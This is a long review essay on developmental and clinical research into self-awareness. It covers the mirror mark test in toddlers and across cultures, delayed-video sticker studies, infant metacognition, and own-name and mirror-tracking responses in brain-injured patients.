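Gallup thinks that passing the mark test shows a concept of self. He argues that a creature can only work out whose reflection it is seeing if it already has some sense of who it is. In his 1977 article he distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and equated the second with self-awareness. He later argued that a self-aware creature can use its own experience to infer what others feel and want. Some evidence from children fits this. Toddlers who recognise themselves tend to show more empathy, use more personal pronouns and engage in more pretend play. But all of these also increase with age, and Gallup and his colleagues admit that studies can rarely rule out age as the explanation.

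On a simpler account, a toddler can pass the test without thinking about herself. When she lifts her arm in front of a mirror, she feels it rise and sees an arm rise at the same moment. With practice she may learn that what she sees in the mirror is happening to the body she feels. She can then use the mirror to guide her hand to the mark, as a driver uses a rear-view mirror to reverse into a space. Heyes argued similarly that an animal using a mirror this way only has to tell signals from its own body apart from other signals, which any animal that avoids bumping into things can already do.

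A 1981 experiment with pigeons appears to support the simpler account. Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find things. The pigeons then pecked towards a dot that they could see only in the mirror. If a pigeon can do this by combining two trained habits, perhaps a toddler does it by combining habits she has picked up for herself. Gallup and colleagues object that the experimenters had taught the pigeons the response that the test measures, which they compare to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They add that the pigeons never went on to preen in front of the mirror, and that other researchers have struggled to repeat the result. These are good reasons to treat pigeons and chimpanzees differently, but they don't explain how an untrained toddler comes to pass the test.

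The simpler account does not easily explain the timing. Rochat and Morgan's experiment showed that three-month-old babies can detect whether a video of their legs matches the movements they feel. If matching felt and seen movement were enough to pass the mark test, it is hard to see why most children need another 15 months or more. A supporter could answer that a mirror is harder because it shows the body from the front and in the wrong place.

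*Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face* (Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter, 2006) reports a more direct test, in three experiments with 144 toddlers aged 18 and 24 months. The researchers secretly put stickers on the children's legs as well as their faces, in places visible only in a mirror. The toddlers touched the leg stickers about as often as the face stickers. The researchers then disguised another group's legs before adding the stickers, so that the legs in the mirror looked unfamiliar. These toddlers did not touch the stickers. A third group saw their disguised legs for 30 seconds beforehand, and these toddlers did reach for the stickers.

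The disguised legs in the mirror moved exactly when the toddlers moved them, so the disguise should have made no difference if a match between felt and seen movement were sufficient, as the simplest form of the matching account holds. Toddlers apparently also compare the reflection with an expectation of how they look, which they can revise within half a minute. This still falls well short of Gallup's concept of self, because knowing what one's legs currently look like requires knowledge of a body but no awareness of having experiences.

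### Toddlers who practised touching their faces

In 2024, Chinn, Lockman and colleagues investigated what kind of experience helps children pass the test. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes how they put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers around 14 months old, who reached up and touched them. The researchers then turned the toddlers to face a mirror, watched them reach for the discs again, and gave them the standard mark test. A control group spent time with the mirrors in the same laboratory but had no discs. The researchers saw both groups every month until the children recognised themselves or reached 21 months.

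The toddlers who more often touched their faces recognised themselves about two months earlier than children usually do. Lockman concludes that babies who pull their toes or tap their fingers are building up knowledge of themselves as they play. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in the journal that published the study, similarly says the work shows that conceptual self-knowledge is built on perception and movement.

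The study is good evidence that mirror recognition depends partly on experience, not only on the brain reaching a certain age. It is less clear that the study concerns *conceptual* self-knowledge. A toddler with a buzzing disc on her forehead feels a spot, sees a spot in the mirror, and sees a hand arrive there just as she feels her own hand touch it. This is almost ideal practice for matching what she feels with what she sees, so the result fits the simpler account very well. But Gallup could say that these toddlers already had a concept of self and only needed help applying it to a mirror.

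His objection to the pigeon experiment may partly apply here too. Toddlers who have spent several sessions reaching for things on their faces in front of a mirror may be more likely to touch a spot of paint there out of habit. The researchers also counted children who said their own name or "me", which a habit of reaching would not explain. If the two-month advantage remained when only those children were counted, it would be much stronger evidence that the discs had helped toddlers to recognise themselves.

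### Brain connections in toddlers who pass

Bulgarelli and colleagues looked for signs in the brain that passing the mark test involves more than recognising a body. The *default mode network*, a set of brain regions active when an adult's mind wanders, is also active when adults think about themselves. It seems to be more involved in thinking about one's character or past than in recognising one's own face. The researchers reasoned that if these regions were better connected in toddlers who pass, passing probably draws on psychological self-awareness too.

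The researchers fitted toddlers with a cap that shines near-infrared light into the head to track changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Each toddler sat on a parent's lap and watched coloured bubbles on a screen while relaxing music played. They then measured how closely activity at the front of the brain rose and fell with activity in regions further back, towards the sides.

Toddlers do not sit still for long and many dislike wearing headgear, so the researchers had to exclude 52 and kept 43. Of these, 18 recognised themselves in the mirror, 22 did not and three gave ambiguous results. The recognisers were on average only about five days older than the non-recognisers, but they had stronger connections between the middle of the frontal lobe and two regions on the right side of the brain. One of these regions was the *temporoparietal junction*, an area above and behind the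 ear that adults use to distinguish themselves from other people.

The finding needs repeating, because the difference was significant when the researchers measured oxygenated blood but not when they measured deoxygenated blood. An earlier study of 15 toddlers also linked mirror recognition to the temporoparietal junction, but on the left side. Bulgarelli and colleagues acknowledge that the recognisers may simply have had more mature brains, since some of their connections outside the network were also stronger. They also point out that they tested the toddlers at only one age, so they cannot say whether the connections help toddlers to recognise themselves.

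If later studies confirm the link, that would count against the idea that the children who pass are merely the ones who mind having a smudge on their face. But it would not establish Gallup's reading, because adults use the same network to remember, plan and think about other people. A toddler might need these connections to remember what her face normally looks like. The leg experiments suggest that she needs some such memory to pass, even if she has no wider concept of herself.

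### Children who recognise themselves but fail

The argument from timelines relies on failed mark tests, and Gallup's own writings contain two reasons to distrust them. He mentions that people born with visual defects who gained normal sight through surgery at first reacted to their reflection as if it were another person. An adult who has talked about herself all her life already has a concept of self, even if she is not yet used to mirrors.

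The other reason comes from Gallup's chimpanzees. If recognition requires an existing sense of self, as he says, then the chimpanzees presumably had one on the first day, even though they were still threatening the mirror and would have failed a mark test.

Toddlers may also recognise themselves but not care about the mark. Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, gave some 18-month-olds the classic test and others a version in which an experimenter first showed the child a doll with a spot of rouge under its eye and asked for help cleaning it. This taught the child that such a spot should be wiped off. More children passed this version, so the classic test must miss some who can recognise themselves.

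*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* raises the same problem for animals, arguing that most experimenters have used marks that mean nothing to the species tested. The exception is the experiments on the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. The wrasse tries to scrape a mark off its body after seeing it in a mirror, but only if the mark looks like a parasite. Some scientists take this as evidence of self-awareness in fish, but Gallup does not.

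Whether a child thinks a mark is worth removing can also depend on whether other people have one. Rochat, Broesch and Jayne tested this in 2012 with 86 children between 14 and 52 months old. In the classic condition, only the child had a mark on her face. In the other, the experimenter and the child's parent wore the same mark. Similar proportions of children passed in both conditions, and the proportion increased with age in both. But children were more hesitant to touch their mark when the adults wore one too.

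Since the children passed at similar rates, they did not need to be the only person with a mark to notice it and reach for it. Their hesitation suggests that at least some of them were comparing their faces with other people's and wondering whether the mark was supposed to be there. If so, they were thinking about how they ought to look as well as how they did look, which is difficult to explain if they were only matching the reflection's movements to their own. They may instead have been less surprised by the mark because they had already seen it on two other faces. Either way, a child's reaction depends partly on how she interprets the mark, and a child who decides that it belongs there will look like one who has not recognised herself.

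### Failing the test in other cultures

The largest group of children who fail the test past the usual age live outside the West. In a 2011 study, Broesch and colleagues gave a simplified mark test to 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, and only two passed. Many of the others stood still and stared at their reflection. The researchers then tested children aged three and four in other countries. The pass rate was 88% in the United States, 77% in Canada, between 51% and 58% in Saint Lucia, Peru and Grenada, and zero in Fiji.

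A healthy five-year-old in Kenya who fails the mark test can still say who she is, what she wants and what she did yesterday, so she is plainly self-conscious in the reflective sense. Failing the test is therefore not enough to show that a child lacks self-consciousness. The conclusion is better supported for a one-year-old who fails, but only because other evidence agrees with it. For example, she does not yet call herself "I" or talk about her past, and children her age rarely pass the test anywhere.

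Broesch and colleagues concluded that children in different places understand the test differently. A child whom adults expect to be obedient might assume that an adult put the mark there for a reason, and so leave it alone. But some studies suggest that toddlers in different cultures also come to recognise themselves at different ages, so not every cultural difference in the results comes from older children who recognise themselves and leave the mark alone.

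Keller, Kärtner and colleagues compared middle-class families in Germany with Nso farming families in Cameroon. They observed mothers with their three-month-old babies, then gave the children the mirror test at 18 to 20 months. The German mothers had responded more promptly to their babies, and more of the German toddlers recognised themselves. The mothers' responsiveness accounted for part of the difference in recognition. Kärtner, Keller and colleagues later studied 276 toddlers in Germany, India and Cameroon for *The Development of Mirror Self-Recognition in Different Sociocultural Contexts* (2013). Toddlers in cities tended to recognise themselves earlier than those in villages. The researchers treat mirror recognition as a sign that a child sees herself and others as independent agents with their own intentions, and they think parents who encourage independence bring this on sooner.

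Research in Vanuatu, an island nation in the South Pacific, supports a similar conclusion. Cebioğlu and Broesch found that few infants there passed the test, and checked several possible reasons unrelated to the self. The failures did not seem to come from a lack of interest in marks or from trouble understanding mirrors. The best predictor of passing was how much a mother imitated her infant during play.

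This could mean that children learn who they are from how other people respond to them, which is close to Gallup's view that the self-concept grows out of social life. But the finding supports the simpler account at least as well, because a mother who copies her baby also acts rather like a mirror, giving the baby practice in matching the movements it makes with the movements it sees.

Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, have since tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural community in Vanuatu. Overall, 29% passed. The youngest to pass was 24 months old, an age by which most Western children have passed, but most were passing by the end of their third year. Earlier studies in similar communities found low pass rates but stopped at 24 months, so they could not show whether the children would catch up. Petrović and colleagues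 also tried a mark on the leg, to see how much the children's limited experience of mirrors was hindering them. Children who did better with the leg mark tended to do better with the face mark too, so some of the failures may still come from the task itself.

In Edison's study of 90 children, the amount of exposure to mirrors made no difference to when they recognised themselves. This doesn't rule out experience of mirrors as an explanation, because all the children had grown up with mirrors and the results may not apply to those who rarely see one. Gallup's chimpanzees needed at least two or three days with a mirror before they recognised themselves.

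If the mirror test favours some upbringings, a different test might favour others. Josephine Ross and colleagues at the University of Dundee compared toddlers aged 15 to 18 months in three places chosen for their different styles of parenting. According to The Psychologist, they tested 33 pairs of mothers and children in a rural part of Zambia where people value interdependence, 31 in Dundee, where they value independence, and 22 in Istanbul, where they value both. The toddlers did the mirror test and a "body-as-obstacle" task. In tasks of this kind, a child has to move something, such as a mat, while her own body is in the way. To succeed, she has to realise that she is the obstacle and step off.

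*Cultural differences in self-awareness* reports that the Scottish toddlers did best on the mirror test and the Zambian toddlers did best on the obstacle task. The Turkish toddlers did about as well as the Zambians on the obstacle task and better than them on the mirror test. Stepping off a mat may take no more reflection than wiping off a smudge, so the Zambian toddlers' success does not prove that they had a concept of self in Gallup's sense. But both tasks require a child to treat her own body as an object. Whether Scottish or Zambian toddlers seem to become self-aware first therefore depends on which task a psychologist uses.

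## Children's sense of themselves over time

A toddler who sees a smudge on her nose in a mirror and wipes it off has connected the reflection with her own body as it is now. She may not yet understand that she is also the child who went to the park yesterday. Understanding that requires at least the beginnings of an autobiographical self. To look for one, psychologists have shown children a film of themselves made a few minutes earlier instead of a mirror.

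### Stickers on film

Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996), in *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, filmed 42 children aged two to four while they played a game. An experimenter patted each child on the head as praise until the child was used to it, then secretly left a large, bright sticker there during a later pat. Three minutes later, the child watched the film, including the moment when the sticker went on. Scientific American's *Are Very Young Children Stuck in the Perpetual Present?* reports that none of the two-year-olds reached up for the sticker, compared with 25% of the three-year-olds and 75% of the four-year-olds.

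The researchers then tested 60 three- and four-year-olds with Polaroid photographs, which took about three minutes to develop. They pointed to the sticker in the picture and asked the children where it really was. Even with this help, only 37% of the three-year-olds reached for the sticker, against 87% of the four-year-olds. Almost all the children who failed could say who was in the photograph, and they took the sticker off when they saw themselves in a mirror. So they recognised their own image but did not conclude from the photograph that the sticker was on their head now.

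In a third experiment, 48 children aged two and a half to three and a half watched themselves on film, either live or after a delay. Of those who watched live, 67% reached for the sticker, compared with 37% of those who watched after a delay.

Povinelli proposes that children first have a "present self", limited to the here and now, and develop a "proper self", which joins past, present and future, only at about four. *Delayed self-recognition in autism spectrum disorder* says that the proper self may require a child to understand different images of herself as images of the same person over time. She may also need to think of time as a chain in which earlier events cause later ones, so she can infer that a sticker put on her three minutes ago is probably still there.

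### Whether the difficulty is with the self or with film

Young children might fail video tests of self-recognition because they don't understand video. Suddendorf and Simcock report in *Visual self-recognition in mirrors and live videos* that two-year-olds find the mark test harder with live video than with a mirror. Neither their expectations about television nor the inability to make eye contact with themselves on a screen explained the difference. Two-year-olds also do worse with video in many other tasks. This difficulty probably explains why a third of the children in Povinelli's last experiment failed even when they watched themselves live.

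It does not explain why nearly twice as many children failed after a delay. But after a delay, the film is old and the child on the screen also no longer moves when the viewer moves. A child who relies on matching movements to recognize herself would fail for the second reason, even if she understood that she had a past.

Suddendorf (1999), in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*, compared the sticker test with a task unrelated to the self. He tested 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds in Auckland. Each child took the sticker test and also watched a film of the room, which showed someone slipping a teddy bear into a box that the child believed was empty and could not see into. If young children's problem is with their own past, they should be able to find the bear at an earlier age than the sticker.

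Children found the sticker and the bear at similar rates. Among three-year-olds, 55% found the sticker and 50% the bear, and among four-year-olds, 75% found the sticker and 80% the bear. When Suddendorf instead gave a mirror to the children who had failed, nearly all of them found whichever object they had missed.

These children understood quite a lot about video. After watching a film of an experimenter hiding a sticker under one of four cups, 87.5% chose the right cup. Children with experience of video cameras did no better at finding the hidden sticker and bear than those without. But the children found it hard to notice something unexpected in an old film and work out what it meant for the present. Suddendorf concludes that this is a general difficulty with reasoning and not a lack of self-awareness.

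The equal pass rates support his view well. He also points out that children who passed one test tended to pass the other, but the link was modest. Half the children passed both, compared with about 42% expected if the tests had been unrelated. A defender of Povinelli could also reply that a child who cannot connect a box's past with its present is unlikely to connect her own past with her present. In that case, the sense of a continuing self would be one use of a more general grasp of time.

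Another of Suddendorf's objections is harder to answer. The experimenter puts the sticker on without letting the child notice, so the child has no memory of it. A child who remembers yesterday in detail could therefore fail, while another could pass by seeing a sticker on the screen and checking her head, without thinking about the past at all. Some of the children in Auckland were very surprised to find something on their heads.

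A later experiment makes it less likely that older children reach up merely to check for a sticker. In 1998, according to Scientific American, Povinelli and Simon showed 88 children aged three to five a film that was either three minutes or a week old. Fewer than half of the three-year-olds reached up in either case. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds did so after three minutes, but after a week, the older the children were, the less often they reached. They seem to have understood that a sticker from last week would no longer be there. Failing the test before the age of four is little evidence of whether a child knows that she has a past. But if an older child passes it and ignores the week-old sticker, that is reasonable evidence that she knows.

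### "Me", "mine" and embarrassment

Children begin to use words such as "me" and "mine" around their second birthday. These words are harder to learn than names because what they refer to depends on who is speaking. A toddler who took her mother's "me" to be a name would use it for her mother.

Even children who can use these words correctly do not always apply them to pictures of themselves. Rochat recounts that Piaget's daughter Jacqueline, at 23 months, sometimes called the child in a photograph "me" and sometimes "Jacqueline". He also describes a three-year-old in one of Povinelli's studies who watched herself on television with a sticker on her forehead. She said it was Jennifer, her own name, and then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" She recognised the girl and the shirt, but still spoke of the girl as someone else.

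In Suddendorf's study, 70% of four-year-olds and 35% of three-year-olds called their filmed image "me". Povinelli and his colleagues found that children who failed the test with photographs were more likely to use distancing phrases such as "his head". But Suddendorf found no significant link between children using their own names and failing to find the sticker. Children hear adults point to pictures of them and say their names, so a child who answers "Jennifer" may only be doing the same.

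The embarrassment that Amsterdam saw in children at the mirror appears at about the same time as these words. Many two-year-olds freeze at the sight of themselves, tuck their heads into their shoulders or hide their faces behind their hands. Rochat thinks they have realised that the mirror shows them as other people see them, and that this does not match how they feel from the inside.

Two-year-olds who act shy in front of a mirror may think the reflection is another child who will not stop staring. Rochat doubts this, because babies of five or six months already look longer at a film of another baby than at one of themselves. But he also says this preference shows only that their own face is familiar, not that they know it is theirs, so it can't establish that a shy two-year-old knows who is in the mirror.

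Rochat compares the toddlers with adults of the Biami, a people of Papua New Guinea who reportedly had no mirrors. When an anthropologist showed them their own images, they covered their mouths, ducked their heads and stood transfixed. These adults were obviously self-conscious already, but seeing themselves from the outside was new to them. Most Western toddlers have seen their own image for months before it starts to bother them, so it is more likely that their understanding has changed.

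The change may not be entirely new. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) mentions a theory that babies already experience themselves as the object of someone's attention at around two months, when they smile coyly and turn their heads away. On that view, the two-year-old hiding her face feels a more developed form of something she has felt since early infancy.

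### Knowing that one does not know

People also show self-awareness when they keep track of how much they know, which Zeman lists under self-monitoring. Psychologists long thought this ability developed late, because children under four are poor at saying what they know and tend to overestimate it. More recent experiments have tested infants without requiring them to speak.

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, drew a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, and then asked the infant to point to the right box. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned beforehand that if they looked at their parent, the parent would show them where the toy was. The other half had not,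 and had to choose for themselves.

When they pointed, infants who could ask for help were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who could not. They gave fewer wrong answers but about as many right ones, as we would expect if they asked mainly when they were about to make a mistake. Those who asked for help did so more often when the delay was longer or when they had not seen the object being hidden.

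Some infants in the other group looked at their parents, but not more often on the harder trials. This makes it less likely that infants who remember nothing just turn to a parent for comfort, though looking was less rewarding in this group because the parents had been told not to respond. The ability was also far from universal, since 14 of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did.

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, looked for something similar at younger ages. They asked 29 infants aged 18 months to point to the box that held a toy, then let them search in it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the infants could not find out whether they were right. They still searched longer when they had chosen correctly, at least after the shortest delay. In a second experiment, infants received a box they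 could not open. They could either ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box, and they stuck with their choice more often when it was right.

The researchers also tested 55 infants aged 12 months, when hardly any child passes the mark test. A face flashed on one side of a screen, and the infants then tended to look to that side. When the flash was long enough to see and an infant looked the wrong way, the infant's brain produced a signal like the one that follows mistakes in adults. The signal came about 400 milliseconds after the error, compared with about 100 milliseconds in adults.

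Some kind of self-monitoring therefore seems to begin before children recognize themselves in a mirror. Gliga and Southgate (2016), in *Metacognition*, find this puzzling because a one-year-old who knows that *she* has made a mistake would seem to need a concept of self, and her failure to recognize herself in a mirror suggests she lacks one.

One possible explanation is that the monitoring requires less self-awareness than it seems to. Gliga and Southgate suggest that the 18-month-olds may have pointed too hastily and then remembered where the toy was. In that case, they stopped searching because of a thought about the toy, not about themselves. Scientists also disagree about whether the brain signal shows that even an adult is aware of the error. Rats persist longer with a choice when it is right, much as the infants do. Gliga and Southgate distinguish feeling uncertain from knowing what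 that feeling is.

Goupil and her colleagues argue that infants who ask for help must consciously experience their uncertainty, because they communicate it to someone else. This argument is stronger, but it concerns 20-month-olds, many of whom can already recognise themselves in a mirror. *I don't know but I know who to ask* reports that 12-month-olds turn selectively to a knowledgeable adult when they need information. This is earlier than mirror recognition, but an infant could learn whom to look at without thinking about her own ignorance.

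The evidence that most clearly comes before mirror recognition is also the easiest to explain without reflective self-consciousness, so it is still plausible that one-year-olds are conscious without being self-conscious in this way.

Children's spoken answers also do not reliably show when this knowledge begins. In earlier experiments, children who knew that one of several toys was in a box, but not which one, often claimed to know, even at age six. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, gave German children a reason to be honest. A partner who needed to name a hidden toy animal to win a sticker asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" When three-year-olds had not seen the animal, they admitted that they did not know on 81% of trials in one experiment and 63% in another. When they had seen it, they almost never said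 this.

Three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 45% of trials when the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question, which was not reliably worse than when they had to help a partner. Meyer and her colleagues had expected children to do better when helping a partner. The rates in two earlier studies were 22% and 30%, so something about the new task evidently helped, perhaps the clear contrast between trials where the children could see the animal and trials where they could not.

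### Levels, layers and uneven growth

Rochat arranges many of these abilities into five levels, starting with the newborn's sense of her own body. He adds a level 0 for having no self-awareness.

| Level | Approximate age | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | None given | Taking a reflection for part of the surroundings, like a bird that flies into a mirror |
| 1. Differentiation | Birth | Telling one's own body apart from other things |
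| 2. Situation | 2 months | Sensing where one's body is in relation to other things, and later judging whether they are within reach |
| 3. Identification | 18 months | Recognising the reflection as "me" |
| 4. Permanence | 3 to 4 years | Recognising oneself in old films and photographs |
| 5. Self-consciousness | 4 to 5 years | Imagining how one appears in other people's minds |

Children keep the lower levels of self-awareness as they gain higher ones. Rochat compares self-awareness to an onion that grows by adding layers, and thinks adults move between the levels all day. A tennis player in a rally relies on the first two levels, and she will probably play worse if she starts thinking about her backhand. Someone absorbed in a film may stop being aware of herself altogether, and an adult startled by her own reflection is briefly back at level 0.

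If the layers are separable, a brain injury might remove the later ones and leave the earlier ones working. The tennis player does not show that they are separable, because she could reflect on herself at any moment, as could the driver who changes lanes without thinking about herself.

The data fit the idea of layers better than that of distinct stages. Some abilities tend to appear in a fixed order. For example, three-year-olds who fail with a delayed film can nearly always pass with a mirror. But Suddendorf gave the mirror only to children who had failed with the film, so he could not have found a child who passed with the film and failed with the mirror. Other abilities do not fit the levels neatly. Embarrassment appears at age two, although Rochat puts awareness of other people's view of oneself at level 5. He acknowledges that the connection between the two is largely a mystery.

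If one underlying self passed through each level in turn, children who were ahead at one level should tend to be ahead at the next. Kristen-Antonow and her colleagues tested this by following 89 children in Munich from nine months to four years. Forty-nine children had results for both recognising themselves in a mirror at 24 months and finding the sticker after a delayed film at four, and the two were only weakly related. The correlation was 0.26, which fell short of the usual threshold for significance and means that one result accounted for about 7% of the variation in the other.

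A different ability at 12 months predicted the later result slightly better. Infants who paid more attention to an adult who copied them than to one who did something else tended to do better with the film three years later, but they were no more likely to recognise themselves in the mirror at two. The researchers describe the self as having several moderately connected dimensions. The samples were small and toddlers behave inconsistently, so the true connections could be stronger or weaker than these figures.

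Progress within a single ability can also be uneven. In an experiment by Meyer, three-year-olds admitted their ignorance on 81% of trials, but five-year-olds did so on only 61%.

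## Patients who cannot respond: tests with their own name and face

Even the youngest children in the sticker experiments could reach their heads, but many patients can neither reach nor speak in the first weeks after a severe brain injury. Clinicians therefore look for smaller responses, such as eye movements, changes in the brain's electrical activity or slight sweating on the palm. They often use the patient's own name or face to prompt these responses, because both readily catch attention. People at a noisy party, for example, tend to notice their own name in a conversation they were ignoring. Demertzi and colleagues describe a study in which more patients turned their head or eyes towards a voice saying their name than towards a ringing bell, although a voice may attract attention whatever it says.

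Clinicians mainly want to know whether the patient is conscious at all. But a patient who recognised her own name or face would also show reflective self-consciousness, so it matters whether these tests detect recognition.

### Following a mirror

The standard bedside examination is the *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*. It has 23 items in six groups, covering hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Eleven items count as signs of the minimally conscious state, and two more show that a patient has emerged from it. *Which behaviors are first to emerge during recovery of consciousness* (Martens, Bodien and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors who rely on an ordinary examination get the diagnosis wrong about 40% of the time. The scale does better, but patients' alertness varies so much that one examination is not enough. In a study of patients about four years after their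 injuries, researchers needed five examinations in two weeks to bring the error rate down to 5%. The time of day also matters. A review, *Are visual functions diagnostic signs of the minimally conscious state?*, cites a study of 22 patients in which examiners were most likely to see eye-tracking at 10.30 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon.

Clinicians call this tracking *visual pursuit*. To test it, the examiner holds a mirror in front of the patient's face and moves it slowly left, right, up and down, twice in each direction. The patient passes and counts as minimally conscious if her eyes follow the mirror on at least two of the eight movements.

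Visual pursuit is often the first sign that a patient is conscious. Martens and colleagues reviewed the records of 79 patients who had arrived at a rehabilitation hospital in a coma or with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and later showed signs of consciousness. Staff had examined them twice a week. Visual pursuit was among the first signs in 41% of patients, following a command in 25%, and automatic movements, such as scratching the nose, in 24%. Of all the patients, 72% showed only one sign at first. These first signs appeared a median of 44 days after the injury, and between 33 and 59 days after it for half the patients.

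These figures cover only patients who recovered during their hospital stay. They had typically been unconscious for three to five weeks when they arrived, so the study also left out people who recovered sooner. The 44 days are the time to the first *visible* sign, and some patients may have been conscious before that.

Minimally conscious patients are more likely to follow a mirror with their eyes than a person or an object. Vanhaudenhuyse, Schnakers and colleagues (2008), in *Assessment of visual pursuit in post-comatose states*, tested 51 of these patients, of whom 38 followed something with their eyes. Of these, 36 followed a mirror, 25 followed a person walking past and 21 followed a ball or cup. Eleven followed only the mirror, so an examiner without one might have concluded that they were unconscious. The researchers suggested that more patients followed the mirror because they saw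 their own faces in it.

A patient, like a young baby, can follow her reflection without knowing whose it is. In *Mirror efficiency in the assessment of visual pursuit*, Wannez, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2017) showed 22 minimally conscious patients a mirror, a picture of the patient's own face and a picture of Marilyn Monroe. Patients followed the mirror more than either picture, and followed their own picture no more than Monroe's. If they had been following the mirror because it showed their own face, they should have followed their own picture about as well as the mirror and more than Monroe's.

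The researchers then tested 26 other patients with a fake mirror, which was bright and had a surface that changed as it moved but did not reflect the patient's face. Patients followed it more than their own picture and less than a real mirror, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The shine and movement of a mirror may therefore explain some of its effect, though it is unclear how much.

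The pictures were not a perfect substitute for a reflection. They showed the patients as they looked after their injuries, and some may not have known their changed faces. A picture also doesn't move when the patient moves, a cue that toddlers seem to use. So some patients may still recognise themselves in the mirror. In *Assessment of visual fixation in vegetative and minimally conscious states*, 48% of minimally conscious patients fixed their gaze on their reflection, compared with 28% for a coloured ball and 25% for a light. Brightness alone cannot explain this, but only the reflection contained a face, and faces can attract patients for reasons other than being their own. *Eye-Tracking Assessment in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* reports that minimally conscious patients followed photographs of close relatives somewhat more than neutral pictures.

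The mirror's advantage may even depend partly on what the examiner can see. Cruse, Fattizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Why use a mirror to assess visual pursuit*, asked 17 healthy students to follow a mirror or a ball on a robot arm while doing a difficult memory task. Following the mirror interfered with the task about as much as following the ball, so it probably took similar mental effort. But the students' eyes moved more smoothly and paused for less time when following the mirror. Patients may be trying to follow both objects, and the smoother movement may just be easier for an examiner to see.

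Scientists also disagree about whether visual pursuit shows that a patient is conscious. American guidelines count it as a sign of consciousness. The neurologist Naccache would call it only "cortically mediated", meaning that it needs a working cortex but may not need experience. Pursuit does have some value for predicting recovery. *Ocular motor and vestibular examination in the unconscious patient* gives recovery rates of 73% for patients who regained pursuit and 45% for those who did not.

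Automatic movements are even more doubtful evidence of self-awareness. Martens and colleagues argue that a patient who scratches an itch must have some awareness of herself, because her brain has to register the itch, interpret it and choose a movement. But they also compare these movements to the unintended movements people make during some epileptic seizures. The brain could carry out all three steps without the patient feeling anything.

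### The brain's response to one's own name

Tests that record brain activity do not require the patient to move. The usual measure for names is the *P3*, or P300, a positive wave that scalp electrodes record about 300 milliseconds or more after a person hears something that captures their attention. In healthy people, it tends to be larger for their own name than for other names.

Ferré, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Self-processing in coma, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and minimally conscious state*, ran the largest study of this response. Between 2011 and 2022, they recorded 129 patients at hospitals in Toulouse and Lyon, and kept the 112 with usable recordings. Each patient heard a long series of first names, about one and a half seconds apart, which mixed the patient's own name with six or seven others that relatives had confirmed were unfamiliar. The researchers looked for a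 larger response to the patient's own name at two or more of 13 electrodes, starting 200 milliseconds after the name began. Of the 112 patients, 33 (29%) showed this larger response.

| Group | Distinct response to own name | Emerged from the minimally conscious state by six months |
|---|---|---|
| Coma | 11 of 38 (29%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 15 of 44 (34%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |
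| Minimally conscious state | 7 of 30 (23%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Healthy volunteers | 17 of 22 (77%) | – |

The paper's abstract accidentally swaps the sizes of the unresponsive and minimally conscious groups; the table follows the full results.

If the response required awareness, it should be more common in minimally conscious patients than in patients in a coma. It was slightly less common, and the differences between the three groups could easily have arisen by chance. An earlier study had found the response in all six of its minimally conscious patients and three of its five unresponsive ones, which suggested that it might work as a test of awareness, but those groups were very small.

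Ferré and colleagues had expected the response to be unrelated to diagnosis, because healthy people also show a distinct response to their own name while asleep. Sleepers may be dreaming, so this finding does not quite prove that the response can occur without consciousness. But a person's brain also responds to her own name when experimenters present it too faintly or briefly for her to notice. Cruse and colleagues cite a similar result for faces, in which people's brains distinguished their own face from others even when they were unaware of seeing any face.

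The absence of a response is even less informative. Five of the 22 healthy volunteers showed none, although they were awake and knew their own names. A patient may also be deaf, drowsy or unable to stay attentive through a long list of names. The researchers had stopped all sedatives at least two days before the test, which removes one possible cause but not the others.

The positive results have weaknesses too. The researchers analysed each patient's recording in two ways and counted a response if either analysis showed one, which increased the chance of a false positive. The patient's own name was the only familiar name on the list. Patients might also respond to other familiar names, such as a sister's, so a better test would include one.

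### Whether the response predicts recovery

Ferré and colleagues propose that consciousness requires the brain to be able to pick out what concerns oneself, even if the brain can do this without consciousness. They draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that there can be no experience without someone to have it. They argue that if they are right, patients who respond to their own name should be very likely to recover.

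They checked this in 72 patients whom they had tested within three months of injury and who were alive six months after it. They left out patients who had died because some deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment and do not show whether the patient could have recovered. Of the 16 survivors who had responded to their name, 12 (75%) had emerged from the minimally conscious state, compared with 33 of the 56 (59%) who had not responded. Among patients tested while in a coma, four of the six who had responded had emerged, compared with nine of the 18 who had not responded.

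Ferré and colleagues call this good predictive value, but the evidence is weak. A standard chi-squared test on the figures for all 72 gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a difference this large would be fairly common even if the response had no predictive value.

The comparison may also understate the response's value. The response appeared in only 18% of patients with traumatic injuries, meaning those caused by a blow, but in 40% of patients with other injuries, such as a lack of oxygen to the brain. Yet patients with traumatic injuries were much more likely to recover. Comparing patients with the same kind of injury would be fairer, but the groups would be very small.

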